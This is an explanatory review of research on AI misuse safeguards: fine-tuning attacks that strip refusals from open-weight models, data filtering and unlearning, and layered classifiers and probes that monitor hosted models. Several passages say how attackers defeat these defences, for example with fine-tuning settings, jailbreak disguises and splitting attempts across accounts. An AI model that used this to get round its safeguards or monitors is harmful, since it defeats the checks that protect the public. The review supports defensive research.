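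SpecDef is harmless to users because it rewrites the weights without changing the model's answers. This is also its weakness, because an attacker can rewrite them again. Rosati and colleagues prove that someone who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training, though doing so enlarges the model in proportion to its original size. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by controlling the speed of training. The researchers still consider these methods useful against accidental misuse, where nobody is trying to get around them, but conclude that stopping a motivated attacker requires a different kind of defence.

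### From thousands of steps to hundreds

An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, in tests with 28 simulated adversaries. A later version claims resistance to hundreds of steps, in tests with 26. Between the two versions, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined TAR and an older defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise.

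Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas outside testers report that the best defences resist several hundred training steps. The different units may explain part of this gap, since 10,000 examples make only about 313 steps at 32 examples per step. They cannot explain the gap for TAR, whose original figure was also in steps.

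Qi and colleagues tested the version of TAR that suppresses dangerous knowledge, because the claimed benefit for refusal was marginal. They reran three attacks from the original paper, five times each with different random seeds. The original paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and one partly succeeded, with about 45% accuracy on the biological questions. In the reruns, the best run of every attack recovered more than 60% accuracy, close to the undefended model's level. The original RepNoise tests had random shuffling of the training data switched off, so repeating the attack always gave the same result. With shuffling on, the best of five runs at two of three settings made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

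Other seemingly minor choices also reversed the conclusion. Attacks were more reliable with standard training software than with the original team's own. An early TAR model scored no better than guessing on the biological questions in their usual format, but above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. TAR's inventors fixed that fault in a second version, but that version was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

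Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the TAR model on text that lacked the suppressed knowledge and that TAR's training was supposed to leave untouched. Most of the knowledge came back, so TAR had evidently hidden it rather than removed it. Most of the protection disappeared when they prevented fine-tuning from becoming unstable in the first few steps, so they suspect the protection depended on that instability. If they are right, TAR protected the model mainly by disrupting the attacker's fine-tuning, and a more careful attacker could avoid the disruption.

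Averaging results across attacks also made TAR look stronger. Of the 28 adversaries, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset, and only two used the less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that broke the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 65%. The average would be about 28%, which makes the defence look successful even though an attacker needs only one attack that works.

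Rosati and colleagues' tests show that a defence can look durable at one training speed and fail at others. They retrained a TAR-protected model on dangerous biology at five speeds. At the slowest, its accuracy was still only 30.7% after 510 steps. At each of the other four, it passed 60% after an average of 66 to 126 steps.

### TamperBench

These disputes are hard to settle when every team picks its own attacks and measurements. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B with published defences, including TAR. Two kinds of tampering used harmless fine-tuning, six used harmful fine-tuning, and one altered the model's internal activity while it ran.

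Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to try 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack, more than 7,500 attempts in total. For each pairing, they kept the attempt that made the model most harmful without reducing its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its original value. The limit matters because fine-tuning can severely damage a model's abilities. Without the limit, the search made Qwen3-8B appear very harmful, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, and such a model may be of little use to anyone.

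Harmfulness scores ranged from 0 to 1 and reflected whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of harmful fine-tuning was the most effective attack against 14 of the models, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, so attackers do not need an unusual technique.

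TAR lowered Llama-3-8B's worst-case score by 0.12, the clearest improvement among the five defended models. It also cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to about 18% before any attack. Around 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Because the 10% limit applies to each model's own starting point, an attacker who defeats TAR is left with a much weaker model. This gives little protection in practice, because an attacker would download the undefended Llama instead.

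Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models. Four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One of the four, SDD, is related to the self-destructing approach. Two others ruined the Llama models' general ability, leaving MMLU-Pro accuracy at 7% to 9%, yet average harmfulness still reached at least 0.70. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

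The defences did better against a weaker attack, which lasted at most 64 steps and used data that was only 2% harmful. This resembles a company unknowingly fine-tuning a model on data with a few bad examples. Hossain and colleagues also searched for the best settings for two of the defences. One, Booster, cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. A variant of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, which resembles a deliberate attempt to remove refusals, the same models all scored at least 0.82.

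The main limitation is model size, since the two larger models were tested only in preliminary runs, with one or two attacks each and 30-trial searches. Harmful fine-tuning with 64 examples brought Qwen3-32B to a score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-weight counterpart. This might suggest that larger models are more fragile, as the theory of elasticity predicts, but larger models also write more specific and convincing answers, which alone raises the score. TamperBench also did not test data filtering.

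### Longer rehearsals

TAR rehearses only short attacks because it has to simulate a new one for every update of the outer loop. A team mostly from Tsinghua University found a cheaper way to rehearse long ones. Their method, PATCHER, appears in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). It simulates one long attack, records the total shift *δ* that the attack causes in the weights, and reuses that shift for many defensive updates. Each update reduces

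*α* × *L*safe(*θ* + *δ*) + (1 − *α*) × *L*safe(*θ*),

where *L*safe measures how poorly the model predicts safe answers to harmful requests. With *α* at 0.5, training gives equal weight to the attacked model and the original.

In the main experiments, PATCHER ran 15 rounds, each with 300 attack steps and 1,000 defensive updates, for a total of 4,500 simulated attack steps. Running a fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 updates would have taken 4.5 million steps. The whole process took about 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times when the attack and defence ran in parallel.

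The table shows how often a model with 1.5 billion weights complied with harmful requests from one standard test after fine-tuning on three harmful datasets. PATCHER's rehearsals used different examples from the same source as the first dataset, and nothing from the other two.

| Defence | Same source as rehearsals | Unfamiliar dataset 1 | Unfamiliar dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
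| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER did far better than the alternatives when the attack resembled those simulated in its training, but hardly better than ordinary safety training on the last dataset. TAR did much worse than no special defence, though the test used a rival team's implementation, which may not show TAR at its best. Longer simulated attacks helped a good deal up to about 300 steps, after which the gains levelled off. Protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

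The team reports that PATCHER also works on models with 4 and 8 billion weights and against some attacks adapted to it. But the table's results are averages over five runs at fixed settings, so they can't be compared with the worst case of a 40-trial search. TAR looked strong under similar conditions but weaker when other people tested it.

### Why one opening is enough

A defender has to choose a safeguard before release, and attackers can study it for as long as they like afterwards. The protection it gives is therefore the cost of the cheapest method an attacker might use to remove it. Suppose a defence raises the cost of nine methods from $20 to $20,000 and leaves the tenth at $20. The average cost is now $18,002, but an attacker can still remove the safeguard for $20. TAR's objective averages over simulated attacks, so it rewards improvements that a well-informed attacker can ignore.

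Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. If each run of an attack independently has a 5% chance of success, 40 runs give an 87% chance of at least one success. The attacker makes these attempts on a private copy, where a failed run does the attacker little harm and nobody else notices it.

Casper and colleagues suggest that training models against a wider variety of attacks might give broader protection, though they allow that training after pretraining may have fundamental limits here. Researchers have mostly tested defences against fine-tuning, but merging models, compressing them or removing parts of them can also weaken safeguards. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, including a self-destructive one, remain brittle against tampering that needs no training and less compute.

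### What would count as success

No defence can withstand unlimited retraining, so Qi and colleagues propose stating a defence's limits as safe makers do. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim about a model would specify the kinds of modification it covers, the data and computation available to the attacker, and the worst result that determined testers obtained across repeated runs. It would also state how much the defence reduces the model's ordinary usefulness, because a model filled with random numbers would be tamper-resistant but useless.

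Researchers do not agree on how to count a loss of ability during an attack. TamperBench counts an attack that ruins the model as a failed attack. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) instead multiplies safety by general ability at regular points during a 500-step attack and adds up the results. This gives credit to a model that resists for 400 steps before failing, which a test only at the end would miss. TAR came last of 11 models, with 0.145, while an undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316. But the measure treats lost ability as a failure of the defence, so a self-destructing model that worked perfectly would also score badly. For preventing misuse, TamperBench's approach makes more sense, provided that it measures an ability the attacker needs, because a model could do poorly on a general test and still be good at one harmful task.

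Removing the safeguard would also have to take enough effort to deter attackers. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If removing a safeguard costs $50, a hundredfold increase brings the cost to $5,000, which would deter a casual user but not a criminal group. Collecting suitable harmful data may be a bigger obstacle than computation, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much this would slow an attacker down.

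Preventing fine-tuning from accidentally weakening refusals is a more modest aim, and closer to what the experiments support. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service is not searching for the setting that breaks its refusals, so a defence that works in typical cases can be worth having. Developers would still need to say that they are claiming only to protect against accidents.

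## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Methods like TAR harden a model's weights to try to guard dangerous knowledge that is still there. Data filtering keeps that knowledge out of the model from the start, so the protection doesn't depend on refusal. Someone who removes the refusals gets a model that complies but lacks the knowledge, and they would have to train it on the subject before it could help.

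### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested how hard that teaching is. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. Working with real weapons information would have been dangerous, so they used a harmless stand-in, WMDP-Bio, which is a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on background knowledge that a weapon-maker would need.

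The filter had to sort more than 400 million documents with little computation, so it worked in stages. First, a keyword search looked for about 6,000 terms that another language model had picked out of scientific papers on the subject. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data. The rest could go to a small classifier that assessed what each document was about. For example, the classifier should let through advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens, even though it contains a suspicious word. Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computation as training a model, and the whole job took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips.

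O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the main training phase of 500 billion tokens, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keyword search had flagged, 8.4% of the documents. Their "strong" filter did the same in a final phase of 50 billion tokens, which contained more high-quality and specialist text, and removed 9.4%. Their "weak" filter used the classifier in that final phase, and so removed only 5.0%.

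The filtered models learned very little about the subject. When they had to complete an answer without seeing the options, they did no better than chance. The researchers found no overall loss of unrelated abilities. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plainer account by the research group that led the work, adds that the strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers on the subject, from the same collection that had supplied the test questions. The models improved but still had noticeably less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered model.

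O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a forbidden subject. (They left out TAR as too resource-intensive and delicate.) Circuit breaking started out about as effective as filtering, but a small amount of the same fine-tuning brought the model's dangerous knowledge back to the level of an unfiltered model. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, though it gave the filtered models no dangerous knowledge. Filtering therefore also holds up under the kind of fine-tuning that accidentally weakens refusals, at least where the danger lies in what the model knows.

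Still, 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of these models' pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much. Like Casper and colleagues, they expect good data to be a bigger obstacle than computation. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and assembling truly dangerous material could take rarer expertise.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that another model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored near chance on the questions alone. With the abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model.

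Filtering the training data alone probably can't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in its prompt. Answering from a passage takes general reading ability, and a model that couldn't use unfamiliar facts in its prompt would be of little use. The weakness matters most for agents, which can search the web and collect the missing documents themselves.

Adding circuit breaking to filtered models made it harder to get correct answers from them, even when the prompt included the abstract. But fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking, so an attacker could fine-tune the model and then supply the abstract. No combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood this staged attack.

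EleutherAI sees the same result as an advantage for hosted models. A provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when a trusted researcher is using it.

### How much to remove

Two AI companies have also published filtering results, both less striking. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which it had beaten chance. Mathematics scores were noisy, but at the chosen setting the researchers found no significant loss in any harmless subject. The unfiltered model knew so little that the experiment is weak evidence about a model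 that knows a lot. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

Chen and colleagues also found that a filter's quality is hard to judge in advance. Their most accurate classifier correctly sorted nearly all of the artificial test documents. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

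OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss with poor results, which it reported alongside its worst-case tests of the model. It reused the filters for weapons-related text that it had built for GPT-4o, and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. It then trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and did the same with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not halved. When OpenAI compared the two, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, and the company concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

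This is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks. The comparison mostly tests the effect of halving the number of biology papers, and a model trained on half as many is still trained on a great many. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject altogether, and compared models that differed only in their training data. Casper and colleagues suggest that the results of filtering may depend on how developers do it, and complain that companies often don't publish how much data they removed.

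Removing whole documents can also leave useful information behind in the documents that remain. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from French sentences quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology. In their most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and skipped these positions when adjusting the model's weights.

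Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the token-filtered model scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, which is encouraging because the most dangerous models are likely to be large. However, these ratios measure how little medicine the models had learned, and teaching it to them afterwards could take much less computation than the ratios suggest.

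### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on text with less toxic or harmful content were sometimes easier to trick, even after safety training, than models trained on unfiltered text. When they tested models from one of those studies, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better. One proposed explanation is that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

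O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this holds for tendencies but not for technical knowledge. A model can assemble an insult from ordinary words, or agree to a request without knowing anything about the subject. The steps of a laboratory procedure, however, are precise and appear in only a small share of documents, so removing those documents makes a large difference.

Rathi and Radford's results fit this account. Their models trained on data filtered to remove medical text learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, although earlier research had suggested that filtering out toxic text makes a model harder to train to refuse toxic requests. A developer can therefore filter a technical subject out of the training data and still train the model to decline questions about it.

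The subject being filtered out also has to be broad enough. Bengio and colleagues judge that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, and Casper and colleagues report disappointing results for niche scientific topics. Filtering out a niche topic probably leaves related material in the training data, and a model can learn a good deal from that material.

Developers of models that learn from genetic and protein sequences already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals, and that ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. The study was designed to measure how much computation it would take to restore an ability that filtering had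 removed, because nobody had yet tested this for biological models.

### Unlearning and removable knowledge

Pretraining a model again without the dangerous text is expensive, so developers would much rather remove the dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Unlearning is training that tries to do this. A common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject towards a random pattern while trying to keep its activity on other subjects unchanged.

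*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compares RMU with filtering and with a new method, again using medicine as the unwanted subject. The new method filters out medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps it uses some of them for one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

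| Model size (weights) | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then RMU | Documents filtered, with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Unlearning added little to filtering, while suppression during pretraining added much more, especially in the larger models. Suppression also did some extra damage to the models' knowledge of biology. Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for the largest size, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. On medical exam questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of their longest attacks.

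Two million tokens is only about 1/10,000 of the largest model's pretraining data, and document filtering alone failed after just 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

That seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted an attacker's training for 300 million tokens. The difference is probably due in part to what each study measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning enough medicine to pass an exam. Glarou and Jaggi also gave the attacker the most efficient training settings for each model, while O'Brien and colleagues used a single learning rate. Other defences looked much weaker once testers searched for good settings, so the figure of 300 million tokens may shrink when somebody does the same for filtered models.

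Unlearning may be more useful when followed by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one. The new model learns only from those outputs, so it should not acquire knowledge that unlearning has merely hidden. Rathi and Radford describe a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues in which models distilled from an unlearned one matched a model trained only on harmless data. The distilled models had at most 500 million weights, and a developer who used this method would have to pay to train a second model.

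Filtering also produces a single model with fixed gaps. A company that wanted to offer virology to vetted laboratories and withhold it from everyone else would have to pretrain two models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a cheaper approach developed with the company AE Studio. GRAM adds a separate group of units to every layer of the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, its general weights still contribute to its predictions, but only the virology units are updated. Virology knowledge therefore collects in units that the developer can later delete. With four subjects, each kept or deleted, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

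The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a subject's group of units removed knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering did, without degrading general performance. The model then resisted retraining on a small amount of harmful data about as well as a filtered model, whereas knowledge suppressed by unlearning came back easily. GRAM matched filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

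A developer could use GRAM to publish a model without the sensitive units and keep the complete version on its own computers. But Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models, and the experiments measured only how well models predicted text. Anthropic also notes that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for GRAM, filtering, or any other method to separate.

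### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is a likely example of such entanglement, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing or repairing the program. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question for filtering. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI gave a partial answer with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion weights.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws during this training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. Before the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*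 (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The released model exploited 81.0% of them within three attempts, while a version trained without the removal exploited 90.5%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the original K3 had scored 33.3%. The further training therefore raised the score by 47.7 points with the removal, 83% of the 57.2-point gain without it. Most of the improvement evidently came from training that Moonshot had not classed as security-related.

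An attacker could also get the knowledge K3.1 Pro lacks from another open model instead of retraining it. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% by Moonshot's own count.

Government tests suggest the same. UK and US evaluators had found the original K3 well behind the leading models. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach the level that Anthropic's Mythos 5 set in June.

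The model's refusals offer little further protection. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports a test by the research organisation FAR.AI in which the model nearly always refused direct requests for harmful help, but its refusals were easy to bypass.

None of this directly tests the approach in *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot removed data only from the further training of an existing model, which had probably already been trained on a good deal of security material. Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing a comparison with and without the filtering, which few developers have done. A developer that adds filtering this late should expect a modest effect, particularly for a skill so close to ordinary programming.

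### Second thoughts

In autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, wrote that the paper may have been too optimistic. It had reported the limits of filtering, but he thought it should have put them first. Filtering usefully prevents a model from learning something in pretraining, but an attacker who has the weights can teach the model the missing material or put it in the prompt. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution.

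O'Brien also changed his mind about how much the prompt matters. In 2025 he had argued that a model that needs to look up dangerous information adds little, because a person could look it up too. A year later, AI agents were helping him a great deal with programming, which he already knew how to do. Having the information is evidently only part of a task, and a capable agent can do much of the rest. A robust defence would therefore have to stop a model from reasoning about a dangerous subject even when somebody supplies the facts. O'Brien thinks this needs new science, not just larger versions of known methods, and he urged open-weight developers to fund it.

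One reader replied that the worry was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to publish weak models. AISI's later results for K3.1 Pro make that view hard to defend. Another asked which companies were treating filtering as robust, because they had seen open-weight developers say very little about it. The question was fair, since O'Brien himself complained that these developers had barely begun to invest even in simple filtering. A third reader had become more optimistic about filtering.

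### Could a model work it out?

In 2025, readers of the original study raised the more basic objection that a model with general knowledge of chemistry and physics might work out how to make an explosive even if it had never read about explosives. A user could describe the effect they wanted without naming the device. If so, a developer could prevent this only by also removing basic science or by making the model worse at reasoning, and either would ruin the model for legitimate work.

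One answer in 2025 was that language models were poor at this kind of invention. That answer gets weaker as models improve, as the readers who raised the objection expected. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that passed a filter, and they cite evidence that language models are surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from scattered pieces. K3.1 Pro's high score after the removal of security data is consistent with the objection, although what the model had learned earlier could also explain the score.

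Models can probably reconstruct missing knowledge more easily in some subjects than in others. A model can find a flaw in a program by reading the code, then run the code to check. Much of biology consists of experimental results that nobody could have confidently predicted from a textbook, and a model would need a laboratory to check its guesses. Filtering should therefore work better against biological weapons than against hacking. Even in biology, though, partial reconstruction can be dangerous, because a user may need help with only a few steps.

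*Deep Ignorance* cannot show how much of the filtered knowledge a stronger model could reconstruct. Its models were small by current standards, were not trained to follow instructions, and mostly answered multiple-choice questions. A better test would filter a subject out of a leading model's pretraining data from the start, then give the model time and tools to work out results that its training data did not contain.

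## Filters and monitoring around a hosted model

Even if a model can work out what its training data left out, the answer does no harm until it reaches somebody who can use it. A company that hosts its own model can check the customer, the request, and each answer before sending it. It can do most of this without changing the model's weights.

### One request, several checks

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model how to purify a restricted chemical. The request first goes to a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. If the classifier's score is above a set threshold, the provider sends back a refusal. Otherwise the main model gets the request, and may refuse because of its own training. If it complies, a classifier scores the answer token by token as the model writes it, and the provider cuts the answer off once the score gets too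 high, though the customer keeps any text that has already arrived.

Some safeguards work more slowly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) mentions detecting and banning malicious users, and paying outsiders to report ways around the safeguards. When someone finds one, the provider can patch it, for example by adding similar attacks to the classifier's training data and deploying the retrained classifier for every customer at once. The institute attributes some of the progress it has measured to faster discovery and repair, but does not separate their effect from that of better filters.

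Reviewing accounts is hard because serious misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and its filters block 5,000 requests, including 95 of the dangerous ones. Then 98% of the blocked requests were harmless. A single block is therefore weak evidence against a customer, but fifty blocks on one account are much stronger evidence. People searching for a way past a filter tend to collect many blocks, so account review can catch them before they succeed. To avoid this, they can spread their attempts over several accounts or practise on another company's model.

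### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its filters. The researchers start with a list of rules they call a constitution, which is separate from the document that describes Claude's character. The rules name harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A model without refusal training then writes requests in all these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers translate and reword these examples, disguise some with known jailbreaks, and have a model invent further attacks. They add a pool of ordinary harmless text and fine-tune a version of Claude to tell harmful text from harmless text. If a new danger comes up, they can change the rules and generate new training data.

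The output classifier has to judge an answer before the answer is finished. At each token it estimates *p*, the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Training penalises it at every token by

−ln *p* if the complete answer is harmful, or −ln(1 − *p*) if it is harmless.

If the classifier gives a harmful answer a *p* of 0.2 at the tenth token and 0.9 at the fiftieth, the penalties are 1.61 and 0.11. Training therefore pushes the classifier to assign harmful answers a high *p* early. Later in training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace *p* with the highest value it has reached so far, because a provider that has cut off an answer cannot restart it when *p* drops.

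The paper reports separate results for two versions of the system. Anthropic invited 405 testers to attack one of them, a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets a model to answer nearly every dangerous question in a subject. An estimated 183 testers took an active part, spending about 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it useless as a product.

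The later version guarded only against questions about chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's refusal training alone. The attempts included kinds of disguise the classifiers hadn't been trained on, but the test was automated, and no outside testers spent weeks trying to beat this version.

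Another comparison measured what each layer contributed. On a sample of the testers' prompts, a model with no safety training gave a substantially harmful answer about 16% of the time, and one with refusal training about 14%. An input classifier brought the rate down to 2%, and classifiers on both input and output brought it down to 0.5%. Refusal training made little difference here, but it may well do more against blunt requests. The testers had often softened their questions to get past the safeguards, which probably explains why even the model with no safety training had a rate of only 16%.

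Sharma and colleagues also estimate how much partial success would help an attacker. Their best tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step project, the chance of getting one at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation, which they offer only as an illustration, assumes that the steps are independent. But a trick that works for one step will often work for the next, so the real protection is probably weaker.

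The testing also found an error in the software around the classifiers. It let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report seem to contain a universal jailbreak.

### A cheaper filter

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version of Anthropic's system. Further testing had exposed a weakness in the original design, whose output classifier processed answers without the questions and so could miss answers that look dangerous only next to the request. The disguises that testers used also made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Because the loss varies so much, attackers can probably find disguises that weaken the model less.

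The remedy was to score the question and answer together, which raised the cost of filtering by half. To bring it down again, the researchers had a cheap classifier check everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. A false alarm from the cheap classifier merely leads to another check, so the researchers could set it to be oversensitive. It cost about a third as much to run as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If one run of the expensive classifier costs 1, the average cost per exchange is

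1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43,

and the cheap classifier accounts for 77% of it.

The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to activity the main model already computes while answering. Researchers use the same kind of tool to detect whether a model represents a request as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average computation falls from 0.43 to roughly 0.055, about an eighth as much.

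Training the probe required some care, because a dangerous answer may start with several harmless sentences. If training demanded an alarm at every token, the probe would learn to distrust ordinary openings. The researchers therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and give the average *z* at position *t* a weight of

*w*(*t*) = exp(*z*(*t*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over all positions *s* in the exchange. If an answer has just three positions, with scores of −4, −2 and 3, the weights are about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992. The probe is penalised almost entirely for its judgment at the last position, where it is most confident of harm. The averaging also keeps one odd token from stopping an answer, since fifteen scores of −3 and one of 5 average −2.5.

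When the probe passes an exchange on, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. The combined score worked better than either score alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares four designs. A serious failure means that an attack obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

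| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious failures found | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer scored together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

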